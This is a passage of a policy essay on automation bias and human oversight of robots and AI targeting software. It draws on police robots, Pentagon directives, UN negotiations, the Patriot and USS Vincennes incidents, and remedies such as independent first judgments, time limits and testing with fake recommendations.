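In July 2016, Dallas police killed a sniper by detonating explosives carried by a remotely operated robot. According to *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022), they were the first police to kill a suspect with a robot. The robot made no decision about force. Officers relied on it to reach the right place and detonate on command, but not to identify the sniper, which would have meant relying on it much more.

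In late November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police use remotely controlled robots to kill in extreme situations. The board reversed the decision about a week later, after protests. The policy did not let robots choose whom to attack, so the argument was about whether police should kill from a distance at all.

Police robots in 2026 still depend heavily on human control. Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025) reports that the robot dog Spot can do some tasks autonomously but relies on human operators for decisions. In Massachusetts, police used it to corner a man who had taken his mother hostage and fired at officers. The sheriff's office in Camden County, New Jersey, has used an unarmed, remotely controlled robot dog in about 20 investigations, according to FOX 29's *Police robot dog controlled with Xbox controller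 can help with de-escalation*. Seattle's bomb squad bought a Spot in 2026 for $360,000 (TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog*).

Rules on arming these machines are patchy. California requires police to get elected officials' approval for military-style equipment, which is why San Francisco's supervisors held a vote. But a July 2026 commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, argues that whether US police arm drones currently depends more on manufacturers' ethics than on law. It quotes the head of Skydio, a major supplier of police drones, calling company bans on certain uses "misguided".

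Police officers who control a robot remotely can still over-trust it, because its software can give advice even when the decision is theirs. If the software draws a box around a phone and labels it a gun, the officer holding the controller has to decide whether to believe the label. Such labels made no significant difference to the Australian cadets, but none of the studies described above tested police officers in the same way.

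### Which military findings carry over

The finding that trust depends on the task probably applies to police too, who use Spot for jobs as different as inspecting drug labs and cornering armed suspects. Asking officers to record an opinion before they see the software's answer could also help, if only by showing where they disagree with it.

The rates from military experiments don't apply to police work. West Point cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time, but they had practised telling the aircraft apart. A detective comparing a stranger's face with a grainy still may have no such skill, and could be much easier to mislead.

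Unlike participants in the drone task, detectives can also look again, so haste is a poor explanation for the wrongful arrests. In the Florida case, the software flagged the man in December 2023 and police arrested him in August 2024, so they had eight months to find out where he had been.

Armed forces can also set one rule for everyone who uses a machine, as the US Navy does for catapult launches. American policing has thousands of separate departments, so one may require corroboration of a match while its neighbour makes arrests without it. Practice also differs between countries. Selten and colleagues cite research which found that Dutch police treated their predictive policing system as a "helping hand", while German officers had less freedom to depart from the recommendations of a similar one. A German officer may therefore follow such a system without trusting it any more than a Dutch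 officer who ignores it.

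## What the findings mean for human oversight of force

Official military texts call for human judgment over the use of force, and some warn about automation bias. None sets a standard for how often that judgment must be right.

### What the official texts require

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from the directive's first version, in 2012, and CNAS (2023) calls it central to the US position in UN talks. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the phrase without clarifying it. Kahn is more sympathetic because the phrase can cover cases such as a catapult launch, where the appropriate level of direct human control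 is almost none.

Other, more specific clauses require that trained operators be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. The department must test weapons realistically, against an enemy who adapts to them. With some exceptions, three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

The directive leaves out much of what the experiments studied. It doesn't apply to autonomous systems that aren't weapons, so software that only recommends targets to an officer appears to fall outside it. It also requires no senior approval for supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attack, although air-defence crews have made some of the best-known fatal mistakes.

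President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and officials were still revising the text later that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of Washington Post reporting. Congress may also legislate. A Senate committee has approved detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Final passage is uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

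The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, deals with psychology more directly. The declaration, which is voluntary, calls on the states that endorse it to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. Trump's memorandum orders a training curriculum that covers AI's limitations, but mentions neither the declaration nor automation bias.

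The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified, and decisions require consensus, so one country can block them. Kahn noted in November 2025 that the draft text referred to automation bias, the tendency of people to over-rely on machines. On the last day of a session in September 2026, US and Russian delegates pushed for about 15 hours to weaken the draft. They got negotiators to remove a requirement that a person verify AI-identified targets before an attack, and UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* reports that requirements for weapons to work "predictably" and "reliably" were also removed. News accounts of the deletions don't mention the wording on automation bias, so it may have survived. If it did, the draft still refers to the problem but no longer requires a person to check the targets that AI identifies.

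In November, a review conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start that year. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that Russia blocked them. Activists also blamed the United States.

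In April 2026 the US military approved, but did not publish, a new version of its targeting doctrine. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, but it also predicts a shift from systems in which a human initiates each action to systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

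Requiring an operator to approve each strike is very different from having them only monitor. If an operator who must approve each strike stops paying attention, no strike goes ahead, whereas the same lapse by an operator who only monitors lets a mistaken strike proceed.

### Two failures in opposite directions

In March 2003, during the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the jet seemed to be heading for the battery. The battery queried the jet electronically but received no valid friendly code, probably because equipment on the Tornado had failed. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

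A British board of inquiry found that the system's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a friendly jet's flight path could match them. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew couldn't see all of the airspace. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

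On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a missile, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It blamed unreliable friend-or-foe equipment, poor links between air-defence units, and largely automatic operation that suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. It recommended giving operators more control.

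The board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, compared with some 41,000 coalition flights. If the software misread only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine correct warnings, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. A crew that had trained mainly on real attacks would have had little reason to expect so many false alarms.

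The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner and picked up its civilian identification code. But a crew member briefly saw a military code and reported an F-14 fighter. Investigators thought that code may have come from another aircraft on the ground. Others in the crew then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the system's data showed it climbing. The airliner did not answer radio warnings. About seven minutes after it took off, the captain ordered two missiles fired at it, killing all 290 people on board.

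The Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. They concluded that stress and a fixation on the expected attack may have led crew members to distort the data unconsciously, which they called "scenario fulfillment". They also wanted the ship's large displays to show more clearly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

Aegis supplied data that pointed to an airliner, not a verdict that the crew could simply accept, and the crew believed one reading from their equipment while discounting others. That looks more like the selective trust that Dutch police officers may have shown than like algorithm aversion. Still, it means that giving people more power to overrule a machine, as the Defense Science Board recommended after the Patriot accidents, won't help when the machine's data are right and the people are wrong.

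### What a human reviewer catches

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong. A reviewer who accepts 8% of the wrong ones lets 4 through, and a reviewer who accepts 18% lets 9 through.

The 8% and 18% come from a laboratory task in which West Point cadets and members of the public identified aircraft. Nobody has measured these rates for real targeting. They are probably too low even for the laboratory task, because they count only people who switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice and leave out those who had already made the same mistake as the AI. In practice rounds, cadets were wrong 23% of the time and the public 48%. If everyone who started with a wrong answer kept it when the AI agreed with them, the cadets would accept about 16 of the 50 wrong recommendations and the public about 33.

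If the volume rises tenfold and nothing else changes, the number of mistakes rises tenfold too.

| Recommendations | Wrong ones | Let through at 8% | Let through at 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 4 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 40 | 90 |

But reviewers usually get less time for each recommendation as the volume grows, because their number rarely grows as fast. Ten people who each work ten hours have six minutes for each of 1,000 recommendations and 36 seconds for each of 10,000. Suppose the rush makes the better reviewers accept 40% of wrong recommendations (an invented figure) instead of 8%. They would then let through 200 of the 500 wrong recommendations among the 10,000, so ten times the volume would produce 50 times the mistakes. If the volume stayed at 1,000 but a commander cut the time to 36 seconds each, they would let through 20 instead of 4.

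Wrong rejections also count, because otherwise the best reviewer would be one who rejects everything. Suppose the reviewer who lets 4 mistakes through also rejects 10% of the 950 correct recommendations, or 95, while the one who lets 9 through rejects only 2%, or 19. The stricter reviewer prevents 5 more mistakes but rejects 76 more correct recommendations. The stricter reviewer is better only if wrongly accepting a recommendation is at least 15 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one.

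In a planned strike on a house, wrongly accepting the machine's target may well be worse than wrongly rejecting it, because an army can often look again tomorrow but can't undo a strike on the wrong family. In air defence, the two errors can be equally bad. A crew that rejects a correct missile warning may die within seconds, and one that rejects correct data about an airliner may kill everyone on board. A single instruction to "be sceptical of the machine" therefore can't suit both jobs.

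### AI targeting in the war with Iran

An AI system could realistically make a thousand recommendations in a day. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used a chatbot made by Anthropic to identify about 1,000 targets, according to Washington Post reporting relayed by the Ukrainian news site Glavcom. NDTV also reports that the military used Anthropic's tools in operations against Iran.

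This figure is very weak evidence about the quality of oversight. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which would be alarming if one officer had to check them all. With twenty officers on duty at all times, each target could get almost half an hour. The reports don't give the number of reviewers, the share of targets they rejected, or how many of the targets the military went on to strike. "Identify" could also mean anything from finding a new target to compiling what analysts already knew about an old one.

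During the war, a strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. Bloomberg's account doesn't attribute the strike to AI, so it would be premature to treat it as a case of automation bias. People can also put a school on a target list without software, for example by trusting an old map.

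Some targeting experts hope that more AI could prevent mistakes, for instance by comparing targets with public websites such as Google Maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. This seems a good use of software, since a flag gives the reviewer a reason to stop rather than to fire. But reviewers may come to treat the absence of a flag as proof that a building is safe to hit, which would also be automation bias.

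Anthropic and the Pentagon are in a dispute over human control. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that AI isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. But a person who has to make that decision for a thousand targets may still decide badly.

### Whether orders matter more than bias

People in uniform often do what their orders and training require, which is the strongest reason to doubt that psychology matters much to oversight. The Patriot crew behaved as the Army had taught them to. Officers using Lavender reportedly had to check only that each target was a man. An unbiased officer who does no more than that will approve nearly as many wrong targets as a biased one.

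Career concerns also encourage commanders to defer to AI. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, points out in an article for the Modern War Institute that a commander who follows his own judgment and gets it wrong may look reckless, while one who follows an AI can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. Such a commander might defer to software he privately thinks is no good, and a course on automation bias would not stop him.

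However, people under similar orders still decide differently. The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate near the Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. Police in West Fargo declined to seek charges over the facial-recognition match that led a neighbouring police force to jail a woman for months.

Commanders who write the orders can also over-trust a machine. If a general thinks software is right 98% of the time when the true figure is 90%, he may allow 20 seconds for a check that needs 20 minutes. His bias then does far more harm than a lieutenant's because everyone below him has to act on his mistake. Researchers have mostly tested junior officers, or students standing in for them. They haven't tested how commanders decide how much checking a machine's output needs.

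Armed forces should therefore probably start with procedures, since changing one procedure affects every crew at once. But they still need experiments on individuals, because a rule that a human must approve each strike protects civilians only if the human can recognise a bad recommendation. Kahn similarly warns that a "human-in-the-loop" can give a false sense of security.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

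**Training.** The declaration and Trump's memorandum both rely on training, but none of the experiments above shows that a general course on AI makes soldiers better at catching its mistakes. The West Point comparison couldn't separate training from skill, and doctors with AI training still scored lower when ChatGPT misled them.

Practice with the particular machine, including its failures, is more promising. The British inquiry's criticism of the Patriot crew's training supports this, as do the Wingman crews' requests to rehearse faults. Hay compares such practice to units training with a map and compass in case they lose GPS. But instructors would need to tell soldiers how often the machine fails in real use. If the software is wrong in 30% of training cases, to give soldiers enough practice, but in only 5% of real ones, soldiers who aren't told the difference will reject too much good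 advice.

The Dutch drone study suggests that displaying a confidence figure can raise trust without improving decisions. Warnings about individual recommendations look more promising, since doctors did better with a display that included a traffic light for each of ChatGPT's answers. A similar display might help a targeting officer, but only if its red lights mark the riskier targets.

Explanations may also be needed for legal reasons, whether or not they improve accuracy. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that the law of war requires commanders to verify targets and weigh civilian harm against military advantage. A commander who doesn't know what information led to a recommendation, or how the software weighed it, will find this difficult. Sullivan criticises the Political Declaration for not mentioning explainability.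 Directive 3000.09 does call for technology that relevant personnel can explain, but again only for weapons.

Still, an explanation that satisfies a lawyer could make an officer more confident in a mistake. Sullivan also notes a common belief that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain. If that is true, an army might have to choose between software that is right 95% of the time but can't be explained and software that is right 90% of the time with reasoning an officer can check. The second would be better if officers caught more than half of its errors and few of the first system's, assuming they didn't also reject many more of its correct recommendations.

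**Independent first judgments.** Participants in the drone task still deferred to the robot when they had to answer before hearing its advice. But answering first leaves a record of each disagreement, so a commander can order a second look at those cases. Superiors can also see if an officer has changed his mind to match the software 200 times and never kept his own answer when they disagreed.

Having two people judge separately should help more. Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and talked less before deciding. Two officers looking at the same automated recommendation may therefore be less of a safeguard than they seem.

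Suppose two reviewers must both approve a strike, and each accepts 18% of wrong recommendations. If they judge independently, both accept about 3% of the wrong ones (0.18 × 0.18), or 1 or 2 of 50. If the second always copies the first, they let through 9 of 50, the same as one reviewer. The true number will lie between these, because some cases are hard for everyone. Requiring two approvals also means that more correct recommendations are rejected. If each reviewer rejects 10% of them, together they reject up to 19%.

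An army could cap how many recommendations each reviewer handles in an hour, or set a minimum time for each. The case for such limits rests mostly on common sense and testimony, such as the accounts of 20-second checks in Gaza. None of the experiments described above gave soldiers different amounts of time to review the same AI-recommended targets, though such an experiment would be easy to run.

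More time isn't enough by itself, as the wrongful arrest in Florida showed. A minimum time does nothing if officers spend it looking at the same two facts, so a rule would work better if it specified what they must check. Pace limits suit planned strikes much better than air defence, where the enemy sets the pace. There, a force can only decide in advance when crews should hold fire, and accept that this will sometimes get them killed.

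**Testing the human and machine together.** Without testing, nobody knows whether the other remedies work, though testing itself doesn't make anyone a better reviewer. Hay wants the Army to test soldiers with AI at its combat training centres, varying conditions such as sleep and the way the software presents its advice. This would fill a large gap, since almost all the evidence comes from rested people who are in no danger.

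Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic testing of weapons, and Trump's memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for national security AI. The Pentagon's practice is less reassuring. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. The division that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

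Monitoring matters because officers may check the software's recommendations less once it has been right for a while, as some reportedly did with Lavender. Airports address a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into baggage X-rays and recording whether screeners notice them. A targeting cell could do the same with false recommendations, as long as a separate safeguard kept any that officers approved from reaching a weapon. Commanders would then have figures for their own officers instead of the borrowed 8% and 18%, and could slow the flow of targets when their officers' results got worse.
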